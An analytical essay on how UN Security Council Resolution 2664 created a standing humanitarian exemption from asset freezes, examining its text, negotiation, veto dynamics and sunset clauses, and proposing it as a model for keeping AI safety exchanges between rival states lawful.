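# Standing humanitarian exemptions in UN sanctions as a model for protecting AI safety exchanges

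## Asset freezes and the ways an activity is let through them

United Nations sanctions are restrictions that the UN Security Council orders member states to impose on a country, an armed group or named individuals. A humanitarian exemption lifts those restrictions for aid work, so that a charity can feed people in territory run by a sanctioned group without committing an offence. Until 2022 the Council wrote such exemptions for one country at a time, if at all. In December 2022 it adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian work from the asset freezes in all its sanctions. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom then put matching rules into their own law. A similar exemption may be useful for AI safety, because researchers and officials in rival states may need to talk about a dangerous AI system just as their governments are cutting ties, and they would need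 a rule that keeps the contact legal.

### Regimes, committees and lists

The Council imposes sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter. The Belgian Foreign Ministry summarises the article as covering enforcement measures short of armed force, from trade embargoes on a whole country to a freeze on one person's funds. A sanctions regime is a set of such measures with its own legal basis, targets and committee. The regime against Al-Shabaab, an Al-Qaida affiliate that controls large parts of Somalia, is fairly typical. It combines an asset freeze and a travel ban with bans on arms imports, charcoal exports and bomb components, and a panel of experts assists its committee. Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee* (2026) reports the latest renewal of the panel's mandate, on 30 November 2026, which extends it to the end of 2027.

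According to UK Finance (2023), the trade body for British banks, the Council passes a resolution that creates a committee, and member states then submit names to it. All fifteen Council members sit on every committee and decide by consensus, so one objection can keep a name off a list or hold up a request for an exemption. The committees also update the lists. On 4 September 2026, for example, the committee for the 1267 regime, which targets ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida, amended several entries (United Nations, 2026). The Council has no police or bank supervisors, so each of the 193 member states has to enforce the sanctions through domestic law.

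When the Council adopted Resolution 2664, it maintained fifteen sanctions regimes. All of them included an asset freeze except the Guinea-Bissau regime, which had only a travel ban. The Mali regime ended in August 2023 because the Council could not agree to renew it, so *The Changing Face of UN Sanctions*, an explainer from the UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA), counts fourteen regimes.

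States disagree about how many UN sanctions regimes exist today because they dispute whether the Iran sanctions are in force. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered "snapback", a mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran that restores earlier UN sanctions. According to a United Nations meeting transcript, the British delegate said that the process finished on 28 September 2025 and brought six resolutions back into force. Russia and China say that the Iran sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025. If Britain is right, there are again fifteen regimes, fourteen of them with asset freezes; if Russia and China are right, there is one fewer of each. The dispute continued in September 2026, when, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), the two countries vetoed a renewal of the Iran expert panel and Britain insisted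 that the sanctions bound every state regardless.

### How a road toll breaks a freeze

An asset freeze forbids anyone to deal in a listed person's property, so the bank locks the account and the house cannot be sold or given away. It also forbids anyone to make funds or other economic resources available to that person, directly or indirectly. Aid groups run into this second prohibition very often but seldom the first, because they rarely hold a listed person's assets.

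Suppose a European charity wants to truck flour to a town controlled by a listed armed group. The group's roads office, which is not itself listed, charges 40 dollars per truck.

1. A donor government makes a grant, and the charity's bank wires part of it to a local account. No listed person has received anything.
2. At the checkpoint the driver hands 40 dollars to a clerk and gets a receipt.
3. The clerk's office passes its takings to the group that controls it. The charity has now made funds available to a listed group, indirectly, through a body that no list mentions.
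4. The charity's home state has had to prohibit exactly this. The freeze sets no minimum sum, and it makes no difference that the flour arrived or that there was no other road.
5. The bank that wired the money and the government that gave it can see the same chain. Either may decide to stay away from the next convoy, lawful or not, a habit known as over-compliance.

A port fee works the same way, though the sum is larger and a shipping company is usually in between. *Landmark UN Humanitarian Sanctions Exemption Is a Massive Win but Needs More* (Crystal, 2023) draws on earlier studies of aid work under sanctions and adds taxes, utility bills, and food or transport bought from a listed supplier. Aid goods that end up with a listed group can raise the same problem. Crystal also points out that UN sanctions never prohibit humanitarian activity in principle. Delivering flour was always legal,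 but the small payments that a convoy cannot avoid caused the problem.

### Afghanistan, August to December 2021

In Afghanistan, this problem came to affect the whole country. The Council has had sanctions on the Taliban since 1999. The present regime is based on Resolution 1988 of 2011, which imposes an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo on the Taliban and those associated with them. While the Taliban were insurgents, an aid group in Kabul could pay its taxes and electricity bills to the government they were fighting.

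When the Taliban came to power in August 2021, many people on the UN list took posts in the government. The Council had not changed its sanctions, but a tax payment that had been routine in July now went to a state run by listed persons. It was arguable whether paying a ministry made money available to its listed minister, and a bank had little reason to wait for the answer before refusing a payment. Crystal recounts that the sanctions blocked transfers to the new authorities and the central bank, cash ran short, and by October more than 22 million Afghans, over half the population, faced crisis or emergency levels of hunger.

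In December, about four months after the takeover, the Council responded with Resolution 2615, which exempted humanitarian assistance in Afghanistan from the freeze. A few weeks later the UN launched what was then its largest appeal ever for a single country.

It is hard to say how much of the hunger the UN freeze caused. Crystal writes that sanctions "crippled the Afghan economy", but she does not separate the Council's measures from the US freeze on Afghan state assets, and later events suggest that the UN measures were only part of the obstacle. Four months after Resolution 2615, the UN human rights office found "no significant progress" in financial and commercial flows into the country, which it blamed mainly on the banks' caution and the US freeze. The case is better evidence about timing, since the need for an exemption arose within days and the Council took until December to write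 one.

Resolution 2615's exemption for Afghanistan is still in effect. When the Council adopted its general exemption a year later, it replaced the exemptions for Somalia and Haiti but expressly kept the Afghan one, according to the text reprinted in Konstandakis's *UN Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime*.

### Three ways to let an activity through

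A government or a Council can permit the toll in three ways, so that the flour arrives while the freeze stays in place. These ways differ in who must act and in what happens if that person doesn't.

| | Who must act | When | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | The aid group applies; a sanctions committee or national authority decides | Before each project or transaction | The activity stays forbidden |
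| Exemption with a sunset clause | The Council, or the government that imposed the sanctions | At the start, and again before each end date | The exemption lapses and the prohibition returns |
| Standing exemption | The Council, or the government that imposed the sanctions | Once, at the start | The exemption continues |

**Case-by-case approval** gives the authorities the most control, because they see each project before it begins and can refuse a bad one. Before Resolution 2664, aid groups had to ask for an exemption under the Yemen and North Korea sanctions regimes, according to the Global Observatory's *Milestone in the Security Council* (2022). DPPA, which helps to run the system, calls the older procedures lengthy and often unclear.

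The method also needs someone in place to handle requests. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported in August that the Council had still not agreed on who should chair its committees for the year, largely because of the dispute over Iran. The country holding the Council's monthly presidency has filled in. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that these presidents have generally processed exemption requests. But they have done only selected urgent work, partly for lack of time and partly, it seems, because some members think that working as normal would reduce the pressure on the negotiations. A president can also decline a task on political grounds. China, which held the presidency in May, preferred not to circulate the Iran committee's report, and Colombia circulated it after taking over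 in June. No aid request was at stake in that case, but the presidency handles those requests too.

**An exemption with a sunset clause** lets a charity check that it meets the conditions and pay the toll without waiting for approval. The Council then has to vote again at the end date to keep the exemption. Resolution 2664 initially applied to the 1267 regime for only two years, until a later resolution removed the limit. The danger is that a member could veto the renewal, perhaps over an unrelated dispute. In March 2024, Russia ended fourteen years of expert monitoring on North Korea by vetoing its renewal, and the Iran panel failed in September 2026 despite eleven votes in favour.

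**A standing exemption** needs one decision and then lasts until someone with the power to end it does so. At the Council, a permanent member can then use its veto to protect the exemption from repeal rather than to block it. The drawback is that the authorities no longer review each project in advance or have a regular occasion to reconsider the exemption. India, the only member to abstain on Resolution 2664, did so because it feared that terrorist groups would exploit the exemption.

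### UN sanctions and everybody else's

Besides applying the Security Council's asset freezes, states also impose autonomous sanctions, which need no UN vote. The UK Government says it applies the Council's financial sanctions automatically and creates others itself. Its list of regimes includes Belarus, on which the Council has never imposed sanctions.

A UN exemption applies only to UN freezes, so a payment needs an exemption in every other body of law that would prohibit it. The 40-dollar toll can be lawful under the Council's rules and still break American or European ones, if the charity has to obey those as well. China and Russia complained about this when the Council adopted Resolution 2664. Crystal remarks that their motives were self-interested, since both are targets of American sanctions and give little aid, but she agrees with their point, and the Afghan aftermath supports it.

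### AI safety exchanges

An AI safety exchange is contact between researchers, companies or officials of different states about preventing harm from AI systems.

In the first, engineers at an American company discover a prompt that disables their AI model's safeguards, and find that it also works on a Chinese competitor's model. They call the competitor the same evening and send the test results with a suggested fix.

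In the second, government institutes in two rival states test a new model together to find out whether it would help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen. One institute supplies the questions and flies out three biologists, while the other provides the model and the computers to run it.

Suppose one government puts the other side's laboratory under an asset freeze. The telephone call transfers nothing that looks like money, though a cautious lawyer might hesitate over the attachment. The joint test carries far more legal risk, because computing time and paid flights are obviously valuable resources, much as the toll was. Export controls, a separate body of law, could also apply to the test software.

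The Security Council is unlikely to impose such a freeze, because the United States and China are both permanent members and would each veto UN sanctions on their own laboratories. Governments would instead impose the restrictions as autonomous sanctions, outside the UN, which they can do in a day. Under case-by-case approval, an official would then have to approve each contact with a hostile state in the week when relations were at their worst, while a warning about a broken safeguard loses its value within hours. An exemption with an end date might hold, or it might come up for renewal that same week.

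The remaining option is a standing exemption. The one in Resolution 2664 covers future asset freezes as well as existing ones, unless the Council explicitly decides otherwise. Could a similar rule, written into national law before a crisis, keep AI safety exchanges lawful when the crisis brings new restrictions?

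## Defining what is exempt: the text of Resolution 2664

Anyone who wants to copy the humanitarian exemption has to start from paragraph 1 of Resolution 2664, a single sentence of about 200 words that Konstandakis reprints. In it, the Security Council set out what conduct it would allow, for what purpose and by whom, and which sanctions would not apply. An activity is exempt only if it fits all four parts.

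| Question | Answer in paragraph 1 | In the flour convoy |
|---|---|---|
| What conduct? | Providing, processing or paying funds and other assets; providing goods and services | The toll, the bank's transfer, the hired truck |
| For what purpose? | "timely delivery of humanitarian assistance" or "other activities that support basic human needs" | Feeding the town |
| By whom? | UN bodies, international organisations, certain charities, and those who work for them | The charity, if it takes part in a UN plan |
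| Free of which sanctions? | "asset freezes imposed by this Council or its Sanctions Committees" | The freeze on the armed group |

### Broad conduct, undefined purposes

Aid money passes through several organisations, so an exemption that protects only the charity leaves the others exposed. Chatham House's *Humanitarian exceptions* (2022) describes the routes by which assets may now reach a listed person: aid groups pay money or provide goods, banks process funds, and companies such as insurers and freight firms sell services that the aid depends on. The Council's older exemption for Somalia mentioned only payments, so banks and hauliers had to infer that they were safe too. Resolution 2664 covers the bank's role explicitly with the word "processing".

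The Council attached two limits to the exemption. First, the money, goods or services must be "necessary" for the aid, but the Council did not define that word. A toll on the only road into town clearly qualifies, but buying flour from a listed trader would be harder to defend when an unlisted one next door charges the same. Second, the paragraph opens by preserving the duty to freeze listed persons' own assets, so a commander's bank account stays frozen even though a charity may pay the listed group's roads office.

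Resolution 2664 covers a wider range of purposes than the earlier Somalia exemption, which applied only to "urgently needed" aid. That condition suits food deliveries better than long projects such as digging a well. Resolution 2664 drops it and adds "other activities that support basic human needs", a phrase from the Afghan exemption of 2021. In *The U.N. Security Council Adopts a Standing Humanitarian "Carve-Out"*, Lewis and Modirzadeh (2022) note that, as far as they know, the phrase is not a legal term of art. They write that a broad approach might include education and protection work as well as lifesaving aid. They also point out that the exemption applies whether or not a situation counts as an armed conflict.

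The Council may have left the purposes undefined because, as the preamble puts it, needs "differ depending on the specific context". Any definition would have had to suit gang-run districts in Haiti as well as villages in North Korea. The Council instead told each sanctions committee to issue guidance for its own regime. Time may have mattered too, since the members had five weeks between the first draft and the vote and were already arguing about many other issues. Without a definition, neither a charity that pays teachers in a town run by a listed group nor the charity's bank can tell from the text whether the exemption covers the teachers' salaries.

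### A list of actors

The Council could afford loose purposes because it was strict about who could rely on them. The exemption covers aid by:

- the United Nations, including its programmes, funds, specialised agencies and related organisations;
- international organisations;
- humanitarian organisations with observer status at the UN General Assembly, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, and their members;
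- non-governmental organisations with funding from governments or international bodies that take part in a UN response plan, a UN appeal or a "cluster", which is a group that coordinates one kind of aid, such as shelter or health, under the UN's humanitarian office;
- the employees, grantees, subsidiaries and implementing partners of all these, while they act in that role;
- anyone else whom a sanctions committee adds for its own regime.

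The Global Observatory calls this a white-list approach and explains it as a guard against abuse. A sham charity can claim to feed the hungry as easily as a real one, but it will struggle to obtain observer status or a place in a UN response plan. Status is also easier to check. A bank clerk can ask a charity to prove that it takes part in a UN plan, but she probably doesn't know enough to judge whether a project in a distant town meets a basic human need.

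Council members disagreed about how long the list should be. According to Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2022), China and Russia argued for a limited group of organisations, and other members replied that a short list would make the exemption less effective. Ireland and the United States, which drafted the resolution, kept most of their original list but dropped "contractors" to humanitarian organisations.

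The resolution's list of aid providers probably excludes fewer companies than it appears to. The list restricts who delivers the aid, so a bank or haulier does not have to be on it as long as it serves someone who is. A trucking company that carries flour for a covered charity, for example, is providing a necessary service. A company that runs its own aid programme is in a weaker position, because it would have to show that it is a grantee or implementing partner of a listed organisation.

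The exemption most clearly leaves out charities funded entirely by private donations. It also leaves out charities that work outside the UN's plans, even if they do so because the country has no plan to join. *General issues relating to sanctions* (2022), the UN Security Council's record of the meeting at which it voted, shows that the United Arab Emirates' delegate voted for the resolution but warned that "some genuine humanitarian organizations may be left out" and that he saw some potential for over-compliance. A committee can add a missing group, but the Council set no criteria or deadline for doing so, and a single objection in the committee can block the addition.

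The Council's earlier exemption for Afghanistan covers humanitarian assistance and support for basic needs there, whoever provides it, and has no list of actors. That model may have been easier to accept for one country in an emergency than for every current and future UN asset freeze.

### Three transactions against the text

If the European charity whose driver paid 40 dollars at a checkpoint has a grant from its government and takes part in the UN response plan for the country, it is on the list. The flour is humanitarian assistance, and the truck cannot reach the town without paying. So if the Council has frozen the armed group's assets, the exemption covers the toll. It also covers the bank's transfer, as the processing of funds, and the haulier's work, as a service.

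An hour later another truck brings the same flour to the same clerk and pays the same toll. It belongs to a small charity that raises all its money from private donors and takes no part in the UN plan, so this payment breaches the freeze. The conduct and purpose are identical, and the armed group gains the same amount from each truck. The different result is hard to justify except on the ground that banks and officials need a rule they can check.

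The small charity could become an implementing partner of the larger one, but the exemption would then cover it only "while and to the extent that" it acts in that role. It wouldn't cover another truck the charity sent on its own account the following week. The charity could also ask the sanctions committee to add it to the list, or seek case-by-case approval. If the road were in Afghanistan, the toll would already be exempt, because the Afghan exemption doesn't depend on who is paying.

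Suppose a UN agency wants to ship steel pipe and a drilling rig to North Korea to repair a village's water supply. The agency is on the list, and clean water is a basic human need on any definition. But the Council also bans exports of metals and machinery to North Korea, separately from the asset freeze. The UN committee for North Korea states in its guidance that the exemption "applies only to the asset freeze", so anything that another measure prohibits still needs the committee's case-by-case approval.

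The agency therefore has to apply. The committee's web page, *Humanitarian Exemption Requests*, offers templates for a project outline and a detailed list of the items and their specifications. NK News' *UN grants humanitarian sanctions exemptions for food security, water projects* reports that the committee let World Vision International, an American charity, and Agrotec, a consultancy for which the Italian government had applied, bring otherwise prohibited equipment into North Korea. The committee's guidance shows that Resolution 2664 did not replace this application procedure, at least for banned goods, although the Global Observatory wrote in the week after the vote that it had.

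Lewis and Modirzadeh point out that the resolution also leaves travel bans and arms embargoes unchanged. The exemption lets a charity pay a fee to a listed official's ministry, but it does not allow that official to fly abroad to negotiate safe passage for a vaccination campaign.

### "Are permitted and are not a violation"

The exemption binds every UN member state. Lewis and Modirzadeh base this on the fact that the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives it the power to impose binding measures, and used the word "decides". States whose laws treat the exempt payments as breaches of a UN freeze have to change those laws. The Council used weaker language elsewhere in the resolution, such as when it only "requests" that aid groups make reasonable efforts to keep benefits away from listed persons.

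Under the resolution's operative words, the activities "are permitted and are not a violation of the asset freezes". The phrase "not a violation" fairly clearly means that no state may treat the activities as a breach of a Council freeze. The word "permitted" might only repeat this point. But lawyers often presume that a drafter included each phrase for a reason, and on that approach states may also have a duty not to impede the work. *Res. 2664 and Counterterrorism Measures* (2024), a report from a Harvard Law School program, leans towards such a duty when it describes the resolution as a directive to states to ensure that aid continues where the Council's freezes apply.

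The two readings would give different results for a charity whose government never prosecutes it but whose central bank delays every transfer to the region. Under the narrow reading the government has complied, while under the wider one it must also end the delays. The preamble supports the wider reading, because it says the Council intended to provide clarity "to ensure the continuation of humanitarian activities in the future". But the negotiations suggest that this reading has limits. China and Russia asked for language on autonomous sanctions and the drafters left it out, so the members are unlikely to have agreed to restrain those sanctions through the word "permitted". Under either reading, a private bank remains free to refuse the transfer. A drafter who wants a duty not to obstruct exempt work would do better to state it explicitly.

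The exemption's effect on laws against financing terrorism is similarly unclear. Since 2001, the Council's Resolution 1373 has required every state to stop people within its territory from making funds available to terrorists. This duty is separate from any sanctions regime. Under Resolution 2664, the exemption overrides the Council's "previous resolutions" wherever they conflict. Those words are not confined to resolutions on sanctions, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption also limits the duty on terrorist financing.

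The Harvard report *Res. 2664 and Counterterrorism Measures* is more cautious. It treats the resolution as a directive on asset freezes but only as an invitation to states to rethink the Council's wider counterterrorism measures. This view seems better, because the Council recalled the duty to criminalise terrorist financing in the resolution's preamble and merely urged states to consider its effect on aid. It would be odd for the Council to restate a duty in the preamble and then override it, without saying so, four paragraphs into the text. The covered charity at the checkpoint is therefore safe under the asset freeze, but it must still check the terrorism laws of its home state.

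### The default for future freezes

Before Resolution 2664, each new asset freeze needed its own exemption for aid. When the Council froze the assets of gang leaders in Haiti in October 2022, it included an exemption in the same resolution. If the negotiators had forgotten the clause, run out of time or traded it away, the freeze would have applied to aid in full.

Paragraph 4 of Resolution 2664 applies the exemption to "all future asset freezes imposed or renewed by this Council" unless the Council explicitly decides otherwise. Aid is therefore exempt even if a new resolution does not mention it.

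The exemption works across regimes because of both this default and paragraph 1. Paragraph 1 covers asset freezes in general, without naming a country or group, so it could apply to every existing freeze at once. Without the default, its coverage might have shrunk over time. The Council renews many of its sanctions at regular intervals, and each renewal that did not mention aid would have allowed someone to argue that the newer text overrode the older exemption. The words "or renewed" prevent that argument. The one exception was the two-year limit for the 1267 regime, which the Council removed in December 2024, according to Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024).

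The default also changes which members have to persuade the others. Suppose the Council decides within a week to freeze the assets of a militia that has just seized a capital. Under the old practice, the members who cared about aid had to get an exemption into the text in that rush. Now a member that wants the freeze to apply to aid has to propose that openly and win the vote. Lewis and Modirzadeh explain that narrowing or withdrawing the exemption requires nine of the fifteen votes and the agreement of the permanent members.

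The default, like the exemption, applies only to asset freezes. If the Council responded to the militia with a ban on fuel imports instead, paragraph 4 would not apply, and aid groups would again depend on whatever exemptions the negotiators remembered to include.

### Why China and Russia voted for it

Aid groups had campaigned for a general exemption for over a decade, and the United States had long seemed one of the governments least likely to agree. The Global Observatory attributes the US change of position to foreign policy priorities that had come to outrank counterterrorism. The American delegate told the Council that the UN and aid groups had asked for a clear, standard exemption across all the Council's sanctions regimes. In February 2022, China had proposed a standing exemption for certain humanitarian agencies.

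Security Council Report describes the negotiations that followed. Ireland and the United States circulated their first draft on 2 November 2022. Some members doubted that one exemption should cover every regime and preferred to deal with each case separately. Brazil, Mexico, Norway and the United Kingdom wanted the exemption to be as broad as possible. The drafters put a third version under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline. China and Russia objected. Two days later the drafters put forward a revised text for a vote without another silence period.

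The Council adopted Resolution 2664 on 9 December by fourteen votes to none, with India abstaining. Fifty-three states co-sponsored it, but China and Russia did not.

By then China and Russia had obtained several changes. The Council asked the Secretary-General to report within nine months on the humanitarian harm done by its sanctions, including travel bans and arms embargoes, and to recommend ways to reduce it. It said it was ready to adjust or end sanctions as conditions changed. It also recalled General Assembly principles from 1991, under which aid should have the consent of the affected country. But the drafters refused to include the language the two countries wanted on "unilateral coercive measures", their term for autonomous sanctions.

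Both delegates returned to this omission after the vote. According to the UN Security Council record, Russia's delegate said that when UN sanctions allow a shipment but another state's sanctions threaten the companies involved, those companies decline to supply or carry the goods, insurance becomes difficult, and banks say they cannot make the payment. She gave North Korea as the clearest example. China's delegate said the greatest legal and political risks to aid agencies came from "increasing unilateral sanctions and the long-arm jurisdiction of some countries", and he urged the governments concerned to stop imposing them.

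The Russian delegate combined two claims. The first is that sanctions are legitimate only if the Council imposes them, which the United States and the European Union reject. The second is that unilateral sanctions can stop aid that the Council has allowed. This practical point holds even if those sanctions are lawful.

China and Russia voted yes because the resolution loosened the Council's sanctions, which both governments say the Council uses too readily, and did not weaken their position in their dispute with the West. China could also present it as an answer to its own proposal. Russia's delegate called its scope "fairly limited" but said that helping aid workers in certain countries would be worthwhile. The drafters had reason to leave out unilateral sanctions, because the United States, which relies on them heavily, co-wrote the resolution and held a veto. A text that restricted them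 had almost no chance of passing.

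## Deciding how long an exemption lasts and who can end it

In Resolution 2664, the Security Council set no end date for the humanitarian exemption in thirteen of its fourteen asset freezes, but limited it to two years in the 1267 regime against ISIL and Al-Qaida. Governments that want to keep an exemption past its end date must find a majority to renew it, while an exemption with no end date continues unless its opponents find a majority to end it.

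### Who needs the votes

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, Security Council decisions on anything but procedure need votes in favour from at least nine of the fifteen members. None of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may vote against, but by settled practice they can abstain without blocking a decision (Galbraith, 2015, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*). A proposal therefore fails if one permanent member votes no or if any seven members withhold their support.

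When an exemption has an end date, members must vote to renew it, and a single permanent member can block renewal by voting no. An exemption without an end date continues unless members vote to repeal it, and a single permanent member can veto the repeal. Suppose that fourteen members want aid in Yemen to stay exempt and Russia does not. If the exemption has an end date, Russia can veto the renewal and the exemption lapses. If it has no end date, Russia doesn't have the votes to repeal it. Even if France were the only member that wanted to keep the exemption, it could veto the repeal.

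The legal scholar David Caron named this protective power the "reverse veto" in 1993. Galbraith, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of the harsh sanctions on Iraq, which had no end date. For years after the first Gulf War, the United States was able to stop the rest of the Council from easing them. The reverse veto protects whatever is already in force, whether or not it deserves protection, and it now protects the exemption from sanctions in Resolution 2664.

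This protection makes an exemption harder to adopt. Galbraith points out that members become wary of letting a resolution pass when they know how hard it is to undo. A drafter who proposes a standing exemption is asking every doubtful permanent member to give up for good the power to end it alone. Some will refuse, leaving a choice between an exemption with an end date and no exemption.

Sanctions committees are easier to block than the Council itself because they decide by consensus. Even an elected member, which has no veto in the Council, can hold up an approval that the other fourteen members want.

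| Design | What it takes to keep the activity legal | Who can stop it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval by a committee | The consent of all fifteen members, for every project | Any member |
| Exemption with a sunset clause | Nine votes and no veto, at every end date | Any permanent member |
| Standing exemption | Nothing further after adoption | Nobody; repeal takes nine votes and no veto |

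### What repeated renewals add up to

A small risk at each renewal becomes a large one over a decade. Suppose each yearly renewal had a hypothetical 5% chance of failing. The exemption would then have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of surviving all ten votes. If the risk were 10% per vote, that chance would fall to about 35%.

The length of each term matters as much as the risk. With the same invented risks, the chance that an exemption lasts ten years is:

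| Length of each term | Votes in ten years | 5% risk per vote | 10% risk per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 20 | 36% | 12% |
| One year | 10 | 60% | 35% |
| Two years | 5 | 77% | 59% |

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every vote, that one vote has no influence on the next, that a lapsed exemption never comes back, and that renewal leaves an exemption intact. None of these assumptions fits real votes very well. For instance, the Council can revive a lapsed exemption or renew one in a much smaller form.

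The most misleading assumption is that the risk is constant. If nine calm years each carry a 1% risk and one crisis year carries a 40% risk, the chance of surviving all ten is about 55%, close to the 60% above. But most of the failures now fall in the crisis year, when governments disagree about many other things and aid groups probably need the exemption most.

A standing exemption avoids this series of votes, but the Security Council could still repeal it. Repeal is unlikely because it would take nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. However, the veto protects the exemption only if a permanent member cares enough to use it, and a new government in Washington or Paris may not value the exemption as its predecessor did.

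The exemption is more vulnerable when the Council negotiates new sanctions. Resolution 2664 covers future freezes by default, but the Council can decide otherwise in the new text. Suppose the Council wants to freeze a militia's assets, and one permanent member will agree only if the exemption doesn't apply. A permanent member that supports the exemption can veto the resolution, but that would also block the freeze, which it may want more than the exemption. If the resolution passes without the exemption, the exemption will still apply to all the other sanctions regimes.

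A veto at the UN does not protect the matching exemptions in national law. The government that wrote them can often withdraw them by itself.

### Somalia and Syria

In 2010 the Council exempted urgently needed aid in Somalia from its asset freeze for twelve months. It renewed the exemption through the following decade and removed the end date in 2020, in Resolution 2551.

One exemption's survival is weak evidence that sunset clauses are harmless, since an exemption with a 5% risk of ending at each yearly vote would still last ten years more often than not. A sunset clause can also do harm without ever taking effect, because people have to plan around it. If a charity wants to sign a three-year contract to run a clinic and the exemption has eight months left, the charity's bank can be sure of only eight months of legal cover.

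There is a hint of this in Somalia. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions* (Debarre 2024), a paper for the International Peace Institute, a think tank, cites an aid organisation as saying that the people meant to rely on the 2010 exemption had only recently begun to behave as the Council intended. That is one organisation's impression, and banks might have been just as slow to respond to a permanent rule. Still, if a rule takes more than a decade to change habits, a term of one or two years gives it little time to do so.

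In Syria the renewals went badly. In July 2014 the Council authorised UN agencies and their partners to bring aid into the country through four border crossings without the government's consent. The authorisation had an end date, and the Council had to renew it under the same voting rule as a sanctions exemption, though it was not one itself.

For several years the Council renewed the authorization for all four crossings. In December 2019, Russia and China vetoed a renewal, and the compromise of January 2020 kept only two crossings and ran for six months instead of a year. That July, after further vetoes, the Council kept one crossing, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border. From July 2022 it renewed the authorization for six months at a time, so votes that could end it came twice as often.

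The last term ended on 10 July 2023. The next day the Council voted on a text from Brazil and Switzerland that would have kept Bab al-Hawa open for nine more months. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed its own text, which had a six-month renewal and other terms that Western members disliked. Only Russia and China voted for it.

Both texts would have kept the crossing open, but the authorization ended because members could not agree on the terms for continuing it. When an authorization has an end date, any deadlock over renewal ends it, even a deadlock over details. Without an end date, the same disagreement would have left the old arrangement in place, and members would have had no renewals at which to bargain away the other three crossings.

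Syria's government then gave its own permission for the crossing, and UN convoys resumed in September. The aid now depended on one side in the war, which could withdraw its permission.

A sanctions exemption is probably in less danger than the Syrian record suggests. The Syrian authorization overrode a government's control of its own border, and Russia, Syria's ally, objected on grounds of sovereignty. An exemption only loosens a restriction that the Council itself imposed. Russia also probably would not have accepted the authorization in 2014 without an end date. If so, the sunset clause helped make nine years of deliveries possible, though it also contributed to the way they ended.

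### Seventeen projects for North Korea

Aid groups working in North Korea face the committee's consensus rule much more often than the Council's veto, because they still need case-by-case approval for banned equipment.

Kim (2026), in *UN Security Council to exempt sanctions on humanitarian aid for North Korea*, reported for Reuters that the committee had cleared seventeen projects on 5 February 2026. They had been pending for at least seven months, since the first half of 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *UN Security Council to grant sanctions exemption for humanitarian aid* (2026) attributes the delay largely to American opposition. Most projects concerned health care, water and sanitation, or food for vulnerable groups. UN agencies such as the World Health Organization led many of them. Five involved South Korean bodies, and another four came from organisations in the United States and elsewhere.

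Diplomacy seems to have ended the wait. Two days before the decision, South Korea's foreign minister met the US Secretary of State in Washington. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, a senior South Korean official then hinted at a "good faith gesture" that might help restart contact with the North. Kim cites another South Korean newspaper's report that President Trump had personally approved the change. Neither article mentions any change to the projects. If the accounts are right, water and nutrition projects were delayed until they became useful as a signal to Pyongyang, although an official at South Korea's foreign ministry said aid should continue whatever the political situation.

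The evidence is fairly thin. Both articles rely on an unnamed diplomatic source, possibly the same person, and neither the Council nor the committee had announced anything when they appeared. It is also unclear how much people were harmed, because North Korea had been refusing international aid programmes and aid might not have arrived any sooner with an earlier approval.

Even so, the case shows that a government can obstruct aid under this procedure with little public scrutiny. A sanctions committee member can withhold consent behind closed doors, whereas a Security Council member that vetoes a resolution does so in public, usually explains its vote, and since 2022 has had to face a General Assembly debate on the veto.

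### What the two-year limit achieved

The history of the 1267 regime is the best argument for sunset clauses. According to the Global Observatory, China, France, India, Kenya and Russia had concerns in 2022 about exempting aid from the asset freeze on ISIL and Al-Qaida. Three of these Security Council members held vetoes. The compromise was to limit that exemption to two years, and all of the five except India then voted for Resolution 2664.

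Galbraith's reasoning explains why such a limit can win votes. A permanent member with doubts about a standing rule may fear that another permanent member will later veto any attempt to end it. An end date largely removes that fear, because the doubtful member can end the rule by voting no at the next renewal. Without the limit, the Council might well have left the 1267 regime out of the resolution, which would have been a serious gap. In 2024 the Swiss delegate told the Council that more than 100 million people in the places affected by that regime needed aid.

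The limit also gave aid groups a reason to gather evidence, because they knew they would have to persuade a sceptical Council by December 2024. In the month before the deadline, Debarre reported that banks were investigating, delaying and rejecting fewer of the aid groups' transfers, and that companies had become more willing to work with them. She found no reported evidence that the exemption had led to diversion. At the vote, the American delegate said, more guardedly, that his government had seen "no concrete evidence of significant aid diversion".

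These findings deserve some caution because much of the evidence came from aid groups, which benefit from the exemption, and Ireland, which had helped to draft Resolution 2664, paid for Debarre's paper. The benefits are also hard to demonstrate, as Debarre writes, because the exemption was new, aid groups find the data costly to collect, and their staff still run into other restrictions that it doesn't cover. A sunset clause can therefore force a decision before the evidence is ready. A lack of reported abuse after two years is reassuring, but a trial that short could easily have missed benefits that were slow to appear and abuse that was well hidden.

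The Council renewed the exemption only a few days before it was due to expire. According to Security Council Report (2024), the United States and Switzerland, which were drafting the text, first proposed an indefinite extension. Many members supported it, but Russia wanted only two more years and stronger wording. The drafters put a second version under a silence procedure until 2 December, and Russia objected. After separate talks they proposed a third version, and no member objected by the deadline of 5 December. The Council adopted it the next day, by fifteen votes to none, as Resolution 2761.

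Russia was isolated that week but still had leverage, because its veto alone would have ended the exemption in the regime where it mattered most. It used this leverage to obtain changes to the text, including tougher language on benefits to listed persons, and gave up on a time limit. Its delegate said it was "gratifying" that the resolution contained elements Russia had proposed, according to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting.

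Russia had asked for a shorter extension, so the drafters could always have kept the exemption in force by accepting two years. The Syrian authorization lapsed after each side refused the other's terms. With the 1267 exemption, Russia gave way on the length and the drafters on the wording.

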